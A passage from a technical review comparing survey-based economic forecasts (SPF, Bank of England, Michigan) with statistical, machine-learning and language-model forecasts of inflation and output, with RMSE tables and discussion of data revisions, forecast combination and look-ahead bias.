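| RMSE ratio to the ARMA(1,1), one year ahead | CPI, from 1985 | CPI, from 1995 | Core CPI, from 1985 | Core CPI, from 1995 | PCE deflator, from 1985 | PCE deflator, from 1995 |
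|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Livingston survey | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Michigan consumers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| One-year no change | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best Phillips curve | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Best bond-yield model | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

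From 1985, the Survey of Professional Forecasters' root mean squared error for consumer prices was 22% below the benchmark's and, calculated from the same figures, 25% below that of the no-change rule. The no-change rule beat the Phillips curve models in 72 of 80 comparisons, which supports Atkeson and Ohanian's finding. Bond-yield models beat the ARMA model in only 8 of 120 comparisons.

The comparison probably understates the surveys' lead. Ang and colleagues picked the best Phillips curve and the best bond-yield model for each column after seeing the results, which no forecaster could have done, and some of their models used revised data. The models also had data for the whole quarter, whereas SPF panelists replied in the middle of it. Fresher data therefore cannot explain the panel's lead here, although it explained much of the panel's lead in forecasts of the current quarter.

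One time-series model beat the SPF on consumer prices from 1995, with a ratio of 0.76. It allowed inflation to switch between a more persistent state and a less persistent one. But a user could not have known to choose it, because at the end of every quarter from late 1995 to late 2001, the SPF had the best record to date on all three versions of the CPI that Ang and colleagues tested.

They also estimated how best to combine the SPF with the ARMA model. In data from 1985 onward, the best weight on the SPF's consumer price forecast was 1.05, so the model added nothing. In data from 1995 onward, the best weight was 0.87. With only about seven separate years of data, this weight was not statistically significant once they allowed for uncertainty in the model's estimates.

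Ang and colleagues suggest that forecasters may adapt to changes in the economy faster than models estimated on long samples. The longer record of the Livingston survey does not fit that explanation well. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, a working paper by Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2005), reports that the survey's RMSE was 5% higher than the ARMA model's for 1960 to 1985 and 21% lower for 1986 to 2002. The economists surveyed missed the rises in inflation of 1967–71, 1972–75 and 1978–81. Their advantage appeared only after inflation had come down, at about the same time as forecasters' lead on output growth shrank.

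The Michigan results raise a different doubt. Consumers did nearly as well as professionals on the CPI, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.86, so much of the survey's success may come from averaging many people's views. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared the SPF with the Michigan survey by splitting each one's average error into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

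For squared errors, uncertainty is the variance of inflation, which is the mean squared error of someone who always predicted its average. Discrimination is how much forecasts reduce that error by distinguishing high inflation from low, after a linear correction for bias. Miscalibration is the error that this correction would remove. The two groups did not differ significantly in average accuracy and had similar calibration, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

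### Does the price index explain the conflicting results?

The surveys lost on the PCE deflator, but all three ask respondents about consumer prices, not that index. From 1986 to 2002 CPI inflation averaged 3.1% and PCE inflation 2.6%, so even a perfect CPI forecast would have been half a point too high on average. When Ang and colleagues linearly adjusted the SPF's forecasts for bias, its ratio on the PCE deflator fell from 1.20 to 0.98 in the sample from 1985, and from 1.25 to 0.92 in the sample from 1995. Most of the SPF's loss therefore came from scoring it on a different index.

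That cannot explain why Clements found the SPF less accurate than an AR model at forecasting the GDP deflator more than two quarters ahead, because the panelists had forecast the GDP deflator itself. The difference between his benchmark and Stark's is still the more likely reason.

Clements's results for consumer prices also look weaker than those of Ang and colleagues, since the panel no longer leads in forecasts a year ahead. But Clements scored single quarters, while Ang and colleagues scored whole years. Suppose each quarter's inflation, at an annual rate, contains an unpredictable random movement with a variance of 4. Suppose also that the model misjudges the average level of inflation with an error variance of 1, and the panel with an error variance of 0.25.

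| | Model's MSFE | Panel's MSFE | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single quarter | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0.92 |
| The average of four quarters | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.79 |

Averaging inflation over the four quarters of a year cuts the variance of its random quarterly movements to one-fourth but does not reduce errors about its level. A forecaster who judges the level better will therefore have a larger lead over a year than in any one quarter.

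The choice of price index seems to matter for comparisons with the no-change rule, which is much harder to beat for a smooth index than for a volatile one. D'Agostino and colleagues found that the SPF fell behind a similar rule after 1985, whereas the panel in Ang and colleagues' study was well ahead of the no-change rule. D'Agostino and colleagues' SPF forecasts start in 1975, six years before the panel began to forecast consumer prices, so they must concern the broader GDP price index. Swings in food and energy prices make last year's consumer price inflation a poor guide to next year's. When Ang and colleagues excluded food and energy, the no-change rule's ratio fell from 1.04 to 0.82 for the sample from 1985.

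### A smooth path between two numbers

*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) compares a large set of old and new forecasting methods. Survey forecasts beat those from models, often by a wide margin. The method that came closest was a very simple one that started at the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moved smoothly to the survey's long-run forecast.

One way to draw such a path is to close a fixed share of the gap each quarter. If *C* is the survey's estimate for the current quarter, *L* its long-run forecast and *r* the share of the gap that remains after each quarter, then

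forecast *h* quarters later = *L* + *r*ʰ × (*C* − *L*)

If *C* is 5%, *L* is 2% and *r* is 0.5, the forecasts for the next four quarters are 3.5%, 2.75%, 2.4% and 2.2%. This is the AR(1) formula with forecasters' numbers, *C* and *L*, in place of the last published figure and the historical mean. Those two inputs are the weakest parts of an AR model of inflation, because the last published figure is out of date and the historical mean partly reflects an earlier era.

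The path is hard to beat because it corrects both faults and requires almost no estimation. If it does about as well as the survey's full set of forecasts, panelists add little by predicting the ups and downs between the current quarter and the long run. Clements's test of departures from the trend also suggests this, since most of the gains came in the current quarter.

A good estimate of current inflation is not enough to match the forecasters. In Faust and Wright's earlier study, the Fed staff still forecast inflation better than an AR model that was given the staff's estimate of the current quarter. A better idea of where inflation would settle could explain the rest of the staff's lead. The path's success does not show that simple statistics can replace forecasters, because its starting point and long-run value both come from them. The path also assumes that inflation will return to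 the long-run value, so it will go wrong when a surge lasts.

### The Bank of England

Since the 1990s, British forecasters have had an official inflation target to use as a long-run value. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, evaluated the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023. One benchmark was a no-change rule that repeated the latest inflation figure, and the other was an AR model estimated on the latest 60 observations. Dividing the Bank's MAE by each benchmark's gives these ratios, counting the current quarter as one quarter ahead:

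| MAE ratio of the Bank's forecasts, by quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To no change, 2014–18 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| To the AR model, 2014–18 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| To no change, 2019–23 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| To the AR model, 2019–23 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The very low ratios at short horizons are partly due to how annual inflation is calculated. The Bank forecasts the change in prices over a whole year, and most of that year has already passed when it forecasts the current quarter. If energy bills jumped a year ago, the staff know that the jump is about to drop out of the annual rate, but a no-change rule doesn't adjust for this.

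At long horizons the Bank's forecasts stayed close to its 2% target, which worked well in 2014–18. They beat the no-change rule up to three years ahead, whereas the UK Treasury's forecasts in earlier decades were less accurate than a naive rule in the second year. A constant forecast of 2% would have been harder to beat at these horizons, but Coroneo did not include one. In 2019–23 the AR model was as accurate as the Bank two and three years ahead.

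The evidence is weaker than it looks from the ratios, because each half of the sample has only 20 quarters. In the first half, the Bank's lead was statistically significant under every measure of loss at only two horizons, the current quarter and nine quarters ahead. In the second half, its lead over the no-change rule was significant at every horizon when Coroneo scored absolute errors, but a few very large errors changed the results under other measures.

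Coroneo also compared the Bank with about 30 outside forecasters whose predictions the Treasury collects. Using one forecast a year for each horizon from 2004 to 2023, she found no significant difference, except that the Bank did better four quarters ahead on a measure that penalizes forecasts more for being too high. Similarly, Chudik and Martínez García of the Dallas Fed found that in the United States before the pandemic, private forecasts of consumer prices over the next four quarters did about as well as those of the Fed's staff.

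Coroneo reports that a 2009 study by Groen, Kapetanios and Price examined the Bank of England's forecasts for 1997 to 2006 and attributed their lead over statistical benchmarks to expert judgment. As with the commercial services McNees studied, that lead also reflects the Bank's own models and data. Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it keep detailed records of its judgmental adjustments. Such records would let researchers test directly how much judgment contributes.

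### The surge of 2021–2023

Annual US consumer price inflation rose from 1.3% in December 2020 to a peak of about 9% in June 2022, then fell quickly. *Advances in Forecasting*, an article on the debate over inflation forecasting, describes the surge as largely unpredicted, although several prominent economists had warned early on that loose fiscal and monetary policy could cause it. Their warnings hardly moved the consensus. In the first quarter of 2021, the median SPF panelist expected inflation of 2.2% over the next 12 months, but actual inflation was 7.3%. In the third quarter, the median forecast was still only 2.8%, and actual inflation was 8.1%.

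In 2019–23 the Bank of England's inflation forecasts nine quarters ahead were also too low, by 2.2 percentage points on average and 8.8 points at worst. The Bank then overestimated inflation for the final quarter of 2022, forecasting 13.1% one quarter ahead when the actual rate was 10.8%.

*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) compares 12 rounds of the SPF, from the first quarter of 2021 to the last of 2023, with several models. The main model estimates trend inflation, the lasting part of inflation, with a neural network, a statistical model that can capture nonlinear relationships. It calculates movements in the trend from 122 monthly indicators, such as employment, credit and interest rates, whereas most trend models treat these movements as unexplained shocks. The table shows the version fitted to predict inflation over the following 12 months, and the ranges cover two designs of the network.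 The no-change rule uses average inflation over the past 12 months as its forecast.

| Forecasts of inflation over the next 12 months | RMSE, rise (6 surveys to mid-2022) | RMSE, fall (6 surveys from mid-2022) | RMSE, all 12 | SPF's RMSE ratio, rise | SPF's RMSE ratio, fall | SPF's RMSE ratio, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 | – | – | – |
| AR model with 12 monthly lags | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
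| One-year no change | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 | 1.24 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Neural-network trend | 2.15–2.25 | 2.13–2.25 | 2.14–2.25 | 1.91–2.00 | 0.23–0.24 | 1.36–1.43 |

During the rise, the panel's errors were about twice the network's and larger than the no-change rule's. During the fall, the panel's errors were less than a quarter of the network's. The overall ratios mostly reflect the rise, because those six surveys account for almost 99% of the panel's total squared error.

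The panel's forecasts during the rise were too low by 3.9 points on average, and this bias accounts for 83% of its mean squared error. Panelists were in effect forecasting a smooth return towards 2%, which had worked well for two decades. The same habit helped once inflation had peaked, so their small errors after mid-2022 do not prove that they recognized a turning point. But a general expectation of low inflation would not guarantee errors as small as theirs, which were only about half a point.

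The network failed in the opposite way. In 2021 a tightening labor market had come before rising inflation, so the model, re-estimated on those months, predicted from the tight labor market of mid-2022 that inflation would stay high. In the third quarter of 2022 it still predicted about 8% for the next year. Its forecasts fell only as new data weakened the estimated link between the labor market and inflation. Panelists could allow for the Fed's sharp interest rate increases and the easing of supply shortages before their effects appeared in the data.

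The network's success as inflation rose should be discounted somewhat. Montes-Galdón re-estimated it every month using only data up to that month, but the figures came from a September 2026 vintage, which includes later revisions. He also designed the model after the surge, with the kind of hindsight that Litterman had warned about. The plain AR model was about as accurate over the whole episode, so a neural network was not needed to beat the panel. The 12 one-year forecasts overlap, so they amount to only about three separate tests, all from one episode.

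## Can machine learning and language models beat professional forecasters?

The neural-network model of trend inflation beat the SPF while inflation rose and lost to it when inflation fell. One episode can't show whether newer methods beat forecasters in general. Newer methods can use more information than the older benchmarks. A small VAR uses a handful of series, but a machine-learning model can use hundreds because it shrinks the weights on unhelpful ones towards zero. It can also fit nonlinear relationships. Unemployment, for example, jumps in recessions and then drifts down slowly. Pre-trained models are already fitted to large amounts of other data, which helps when a series has a short history. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can use news and central bank statements as well as numbers.

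US quarterly data since 1961 provide only about 250 observations, so a flexible model can easily fit chance patterns that don't hold in later data.

### One comparison, before and after the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, compared the SPF median and seven machine-learning methods with an AR model that uses the last four quarters. Three of the seven appear in the table below:

- LGB+ is his own method. It builds a forecast in many small steps, each of which reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. At each step, a decision tree, which sorts past quarters by yes-or-no questions, competes with a simple straight-line relationship.
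- Kernel ridge regression gives more weight to past quarters that resemble the present one.
- TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables of data. It takes the whole history as input and produces a forecast without further training.

The other four are a random forest, which averages many decision trees; LightGBM, a standard tree-building method; a variant of LGB+; and an ordinary neural network (a specialized one for inflation).

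The models used US data from 1961 onwards, taken from a standard database, and Goulet Coulombe re-estimated them every two years. He scored their forecasts from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, and again over a post-pandemic period ending in the first quarter of 2025. That period starts in 2021 for housing starts and consumer price inflation and in 2022 for the other variables. He also forecast the gap between long and short interest rates, but had no SPF forecasts of it to compare with his own.

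| RMSE ratio to the AR model (SPF's rank among the eight) | SPF, 2007–19 | LGB+ | Kernel ridge | TabPFN | SPF, after the pandemic | LGB+ | Kernel ridge | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 1.07 (7) | 0.67 | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.15 (2) | 1.39 | 3.11 | 0.86 |
| Unemployment, 2 | 0.94 (6) | 0.71 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.92 (1) | 1.69 | 2.56 | 1.22 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.91 (5) | 0.87 | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.49 (1) | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
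| GDP, 1 | 0.90 (3) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.20 (7) | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| GDP, 2 | 0.93 (1) | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.31 (8) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| GDP, 4 | 0.93 (2) | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 (7) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Industrial production, 1 | 1.21 (8) | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.89 (1) | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| Industrial production, 2 | 1.05 (7) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.78 (1) | 0.94 | 1.22 | 1.85 |
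| Industrial production, 4 | 1.02 (5) | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.68 (2) | 0.97 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Housing starts, 1 | 1.02 (3) | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.84 (2) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Housing starts, 2 | 1.03 (3) | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.99 (4) | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Housing starts, 4 | 1.04 (6) | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.15 (4) | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Inflation, 1 | 0.86 (1) | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.59 (8) | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
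| Inflation, 2 | 0.76 (1) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.29 (8) | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Inflation, 4 | 0.80 (1) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.00 (2) | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.01 |

The SPF's average rank over the 15 comparisons was 3.9 both before and after the pandemic. Before the pandemic, it was level with TabPFN and the random forest at the top. Afterwards, it was slightly behind TabPFN (3.3) and kernel ridge regression (3.7). But the variables it forecast well changed almost completely. Before the pandemic, it was best on inflation and near the top on GDP, but did poorly on unemployment and industrial production. Afterwards, it was best on unemployment and industrial production, but last or nearly last on GDP and near-term inflation.

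Goulet Coulombe attributes the panel's strength after the pandemic to judgment and real-time information, which help when a policy change alters how the economy behaves. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, indicators such as the production of nondurable materials pointed to a recession, as they had in the past. Every statistical method he compared followed them to some degree, whereas the SPF median did not predict a recession, and none occurred. That explanation fits unemployment and industrial production but not inflation. Inflation's behavior changed more than any other variable's, yet the SPF's RMSE for inflation one quarter ahead was 59% higher than the AR model's.

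The post-pandemic ratios also come from only 13 to 17 quarters. Goulet Coulombe warns that the AR model broke down on unemployment and industrial production, so a ratio such as 0.49 is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how accurate the SPF was.

The machine-learning methods were no steadier. Before the pandemic, LGB+'s error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was a third smaller than the AR model's. The model relied mostly on past unemployment and, to a lesser extent, on new claims for unemployment benefits, which rise almost mechanically before the unemployment rate does. After the pandemic, its error was 39% larger than the AR model's. On inflation, kernel ridge regression ranked fifth or lower of the eight before the pandemic and first at every horizon afterwards, a change nobody could have foreseen from the record in 2019.

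The SPF's poor performance on unemployment before the pandemic is surprising, since Stark found that it beat an AR model at every horizon. Data timing probably explains part of the difference. Goulet Coulombe delayed 37 slowly published series by a quarter, but the models could still use complete quarterly unemployment figures, which panelists replying in mid-quarter had not seen. His adjustment also does not remove later revisions from the data.

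### Language models that imitate a survey

Language models are harder to test on past periods than ordinary statistical models because their training text may include the outcomes they are asked to forecast. A researcher can estimate an AR model on data up to 2020 and be sure that it uses nothing later. But a language model trained on text from 2023 has already processed reports that US inflation reached about 9% in June 2022. If a researcher asks it to forecast inflation as though it were early 2021, it may reproduce that outcome even if the prompt contains no later figures.

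In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) gathered information about real SPF panelists and asked language models to answer in the role of each one. The models' forecasts of 23 variables for 1999 to 2023 were about as accurate as the real panel's. At medium and long horizons they were often more accurate, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to information that the models extracted from past human forecasts. The prompts included only the data available at the time of each survey and the median forecasts from earlier surveys. However, the models' training text probably covered most of those years, so their forecasts may still have drawn on later data.

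Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, ran a stricter test on the ECB's survey. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 50 survey rounds, from the first quarter of 2013 to the second quarter of 2025. It answered each round in 2,368 different roles, such as an economist who studies monetary policy. Each prompt included the latest ECB press release and recent data. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so they treated the six rounds from 2024 onwards as a clean test.

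| MAE in percentage points, human panel / GPT-4o | 2013–23: current year | 2013–23: next year | 2013–23: two years ahead | 2024–25: current year | 2024–25: next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.19 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Core inflation | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
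| Unemployment | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 |

GPT-4o's errors for 2013–23 give little sign that it was recalling outcomes. Recall would have brought its errors close to zero, but it missed next year's inflation by almost as much as the panel did. It more likely stayed close to the human forecasts, since the prompt also included past survey medians. Its one large gain was on GDP growth two years ahead. Memory could have helped there, and this could not be checked in the clean rounds because the outcomes were not yet known.

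There are too few clean rounds to rank the two. They cover at most two calendar years, so each variable has at most two separate outcomes. Iadisernia and Camassa mark every difference in win rates as significant at the 1% level. But even six wins in six rounds would happen by chance one time in 64, so their test presumably counts thousands of nearly identical answers as independent evidence.

GPT-4o's forecasts were nearly identical, with a standard deviation typically between 0.03 and 0.05 points, compared with 0.16 to 0.58 for the human panel. Removing the role descriptions changed the average error by only 0.01 points, although Hansen and colleagues had found that roles improved accuracy. Because the simulated forecasters made nearly the same errors, averaging thousands of their forecasts barely improved accuracy.

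### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

The surest way to keep a language model from recalling an outcome is to collect its forecasts before anyone knows that outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for six months with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The models could search the web, and every hour until the official release they estimated 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices and payrolls. The paper compared their estimates with the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys in the week before each release, estimates from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and forecasts from an ARIMA model.

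Zhao and colleagues mainly scored the models by how well their estimates explained stock prices. Shares move when a figure differs from what economists expected, and past data show by how much. If a model's estimate differs from the Bloomberg consensus, it therefore implies a share-price movement, which they compared with the actual movement in the 35 minutes around the release:

score = (consensus's squared error − model's squared error) / (consensus's squared error + model's squared error)

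The consensus forecast implies no surprise, and therefore no change in share prices. If a model's estimate implies a fall of 0.5% and shares fall by 0.6%, the squared errors are 0.36 for the consensus and 0.01 for the model. The score is the difference between these errors divided by their sum, which is 0.35/0.37, or about 0.95. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the consensus was better.

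GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus overall, though results varied widely between indicators. In simulated betting on the outcomes, several models did about as well as the regional Fed banks' estimates of GDP and unemployment. This is a harder test than matching a panel of professionals a year ahead, because their advantage over simple models is largest in the current quarter. A model could also tie by copying the consensus, which is easy to find online, but Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

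### Starting from the survey

The imitation studies gave language models the panel's earlier forecasts. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, went further and used the panel's current forecast as an input, in order to measure its systematic errors:

machine forecast = α + β × (survey forecast) + weighted sum of other predictors + error

If the panel used all public information well, the best choice would be α = 0, β = 1 and no weight on anything else. The algorithm could choose among about 70 predictors built from more than 300 economic and financial series. It used only data available before the survey's deadline, and it chose the predictors and the length of its estimation sample using past data alone.

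Over 97 quarters, from 1995 to mid-2018, the SPF median's forecasts four quarters ahead had a mean squared error 1.18 times the machine's for inflation and 1.14 times for GDP growth. Its root mean squared error was therefore about 8% and 7% higher. From 2013 to 2018 the mean squared error ratios were 1.59 and 1.22, because the median panelist kept predicting too much inflation and growth.

Bianchi and colleagues concluded that respondents gave too much weight to their own judgment and too little to public data. For example, if public data point to growth of 2%, the panel predicts 3%, and the panel's extra information deserves a weight of 0.6, the best forecast is 2.6%. Similarly, McNees found that forecasters would usually have done better to make only part of each adjustment.

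The machine-learning model also missed the recession of 2008–09, with errors about as large as the panel's. Its lead over the last five years came largely from the panel's repeated errors in the same direction, so those years provide few independent tests. Lowering the panel's inflation forecasts, as the 2013–18 record would suggest, would have made them worse in 2021.

### Why a plain average is hard to beat

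Economists have found for decades that combining forecasts with equal weights is usually more accurate than using elaborate weights, even though some forecasters are better than others. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Suppose that two forecasters make unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the better one is 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the forecasters' skill perfectly lowers the variance by only 4%. In practice, the weight has to be estimated. If it is wrong by *d*, the variance rises by 2.5*d*², so an error of 0.1 cancels the gain. A weight estimated from eight quarters of past errors would typically be wrong by about 0.17, giving a variance of about 0.67, which is worse than with equal weights. It would take nearly six years of data to match equal weights.

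Finding the best weights is even harder for a real panel, because a panel of 30 forecasters requires estimating 465 variances and covariances while panelists keep joining and leaving.

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, combined panelists' forecasts using a method that gives less weight to a panelist whose current forecast lies far from the rest, but also pulls the weights towards values based on each panelist's past accuracy. They tested it on the SPF from 2000 to mid-2025, using only earlier quarters to set the weights.

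| RMSE ratio to the panel's plain mean | Su and colleagues' weights | Weights from past accuracy only | Weights from a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth, current quarter | 0.94 | 1.02 | 2.53 |
| Nominal GDP growth, next quarter | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.92 | 0.97 | 4.14 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Consumer price inflation, current quarter | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.58 |
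| Consumer price inflation, next quarter | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.34 |

Searching for the best weights can go very badly, as it did with the regression, which estimates a separate weight for each panelist and doesn't require the weights to add up to one. Su and colleagues gained 3% to 6% on average across the two quarters, and their lead over nearly all the methods they tried was statistically significant. But the sample includes 2020, and a few extreme quarters probably account for much of the unemployment result.

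Medeiros and Pinto (2025), in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, used reinforcement learning to choose each quarter between the overall SPF average and the averages of three industry groups in the survey. The algorithm finds the past quarter with the most similar record of errors and picks the forecast that did best then. It ranked first on average across 14 variables, but its mean squared error was never more than 0.7% below the overall average's. The reported errors also look wrong in scale, since a mean squared error of about 231 for consumer prices would mean a typical miss of about 15 percentage points.

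### Correcting the average's last mistake

Another approach adjusts the plain average for its latest error. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, start with the example that launched research on combining forecasts, two forecasts of airline traffic in 1953. Their MSFEs were 196 and 188, and their average had an MSFE of 150. But the average tended to be wrong in the same direction for months at a time. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new average cut the MSFE to 103, a larger reduction than averaging had achieved.

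Applying the same correction to the SPF's mean forecast for the next quarter reduced the RMSE by about 15% for unemployment, real GDP and industrial production, excluding 2020 to 2022.

Panelists could not have made that correction. When they forecast the second quarter in February, the latest error of the same kind is in their November forecast for the first quarter, which has not ended, so they cannot know the error yet. If layoffs begin in March, they make both forecasts wrong in a similar way, but nobody knew of them in February. Liu and Vasnev therefore also tested a version that replaces the unknown outcome with the panel's own estimate of the current quarter.

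| RMSE ratio to the uncorrected mean, without 2020–22 | Half the actual last error | Half the estimated last error | Estimated error, share learned from past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

When the correction uses only information that panelists had at the time, it improves only the unemployment forecasts. Using the last error that official data had fully confirmed did no better, with a best ratio of 0.99 for unemployment and about 1 or higher for the rest. The correction also fails badly after a shock. With 2020 to 2022 included, adding half the estimated last error made the unemployment forecasts 26% less accurate, because it carried the huge pandemic errors into the following quarter. It did help with consumer prices from 2022 to early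 2025, when adding half the estimated error cut the RMSE by 10%. But setting the share from past data gave results 2% worse than no correction, since nothing in the earlier data showed that inflation errors would last.

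## Why do studies reach different answers?

For current-quarter forecasts of US growth since the mid-1980s, the SPF's RMSE ratio to an AR model is 0.81 in Stark's study and 1.04 in Campbell's. Both used the median forecast, and their samples share 19 years. Much of the gap probably comes from how they set up the comparison. For example, Campbell estimated his benchmark once on revised data, while Stark re-estimated his every quarter on the data available at the time. Several such choices can change the ratio by 0.1 or more, and some can change whether the SPF beats the benchmark.

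### Which version of the outcome

Statistical agencies revise output figures for years, so a forecast's measured error depends on which version of the figures it is compared with. In Fildes and Stekler's example from the 1970s, nine years of revisions cut the mean absolute error of the same forecasts of real GNP growth from 1.86 points to 1.55. The error was still 1.80 against the figures as they stood in 1979, so most of the fall came from later revisions.

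Data revisions can also make forecasts look worse, as they did for the SPF's output forecasts in Stark's study. They change the benchmark's errors too, so the ratio of the forecasters' error to the benchmark's usually changes less than the forecasters' error does. Between the first release and the 2010 data, the panel's RMSE for current-quarter output rose by 37%, but its ratio to the AR model's RMSE rose by only 13%. That was still enough to make the panel's lead statistically insignificant. The data version hardly mattered for the GDP price index, where the panel's RMSE stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 points in all five versions Stark tried.

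Economists disagree about which version of the data to judge forecasts against. Zarnowitz used figures published about 45 days after the quarter, while McNees usually preferred the latest ones. By 1992 McNees thought the choice depended on who was using the forecast. A trader cares about the first release because markets react to it, but a company planning production wants to know what really happened.

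The latest data also have a drawback, because agencies change definitions as well as numbers. Clark and McCracken point out that nobody forecasting GNP in 1970 could have foreseen how statisticians would later redefine output. They scored forecasts against first releases, and their conclusions were broadly unchanged when they used 2005 data instead. *MACROCAST* (2026), which tests a pre-trained forecasting model on US data, measures errors against the figures published about six months after the target date. This avoids both the noisy first releases and the much later revisions. Clements similarly uses figures published two quarters after the target quarter.

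### Data that no forecaster had

Using revised data changes a benchmark's forecasts as well as its score. Suppose the government first reported last quarter's growth as 1.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. An AR(1) model with a mean of 2.5% and a coefficient of 0.4 predicts 1.9% from the first figure and 2.7% from the revised one. If growth turns out to be 2.8%, the benchmark's error is 0.9 points with the original data and 0.1 with the revised data. A forecaster who saw only the first figure may do worse than the benchmark that uses revised data without having made a mistake.

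Many studies stop the benchmark's data at the forecast date but use today's revised figures. Economists call this a pseudo-real-time test. A real-time test requires using the figures available at the time, and choosing and estimating the model again at each forecast date.

The choice of data does not always change the conclusion. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares inflation forecasts made with both kinds of data. With either kind, a no-change rule was at least as accurate as seven more elaborate methods at short and medium horizons. Replacing the revised figures in Lupoletti and Webb's VAR raised its error for output but lowered it for inflation and interest rates.

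### When the forecaster answered

McNees followed one prominent forecaster who published new forecasts for the current quarter each month. The GNP forecasts run from the third quarter of 1981 to the third quarter of 1991, and the consumer price forecasts from early 1980 to early 1992.

| RMSE of current-quarter forecasts, percentage points | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
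| Real GNP growth, against the first release | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Real GNP growth, against revised data | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation, against the first release | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Consumer price inflation, against revised data | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Over two months, the forecast error for GNP halved when measured against the first release but fell by only about 20% when measured against revised data. The forecaster could see much of the information that goes into the first estimate, but not the information that statisticians collect later. By the third month, none of the forecasts missed the first release by more than three points, but 15% still missed the revised figure by that much.

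Consumer price data are different because the government surveys prices once a month and cannot repeat the survey, so revisions change only the seasonal adjustment. By the third month of a quarter, a forecaster also knows two of its three monthly figures.

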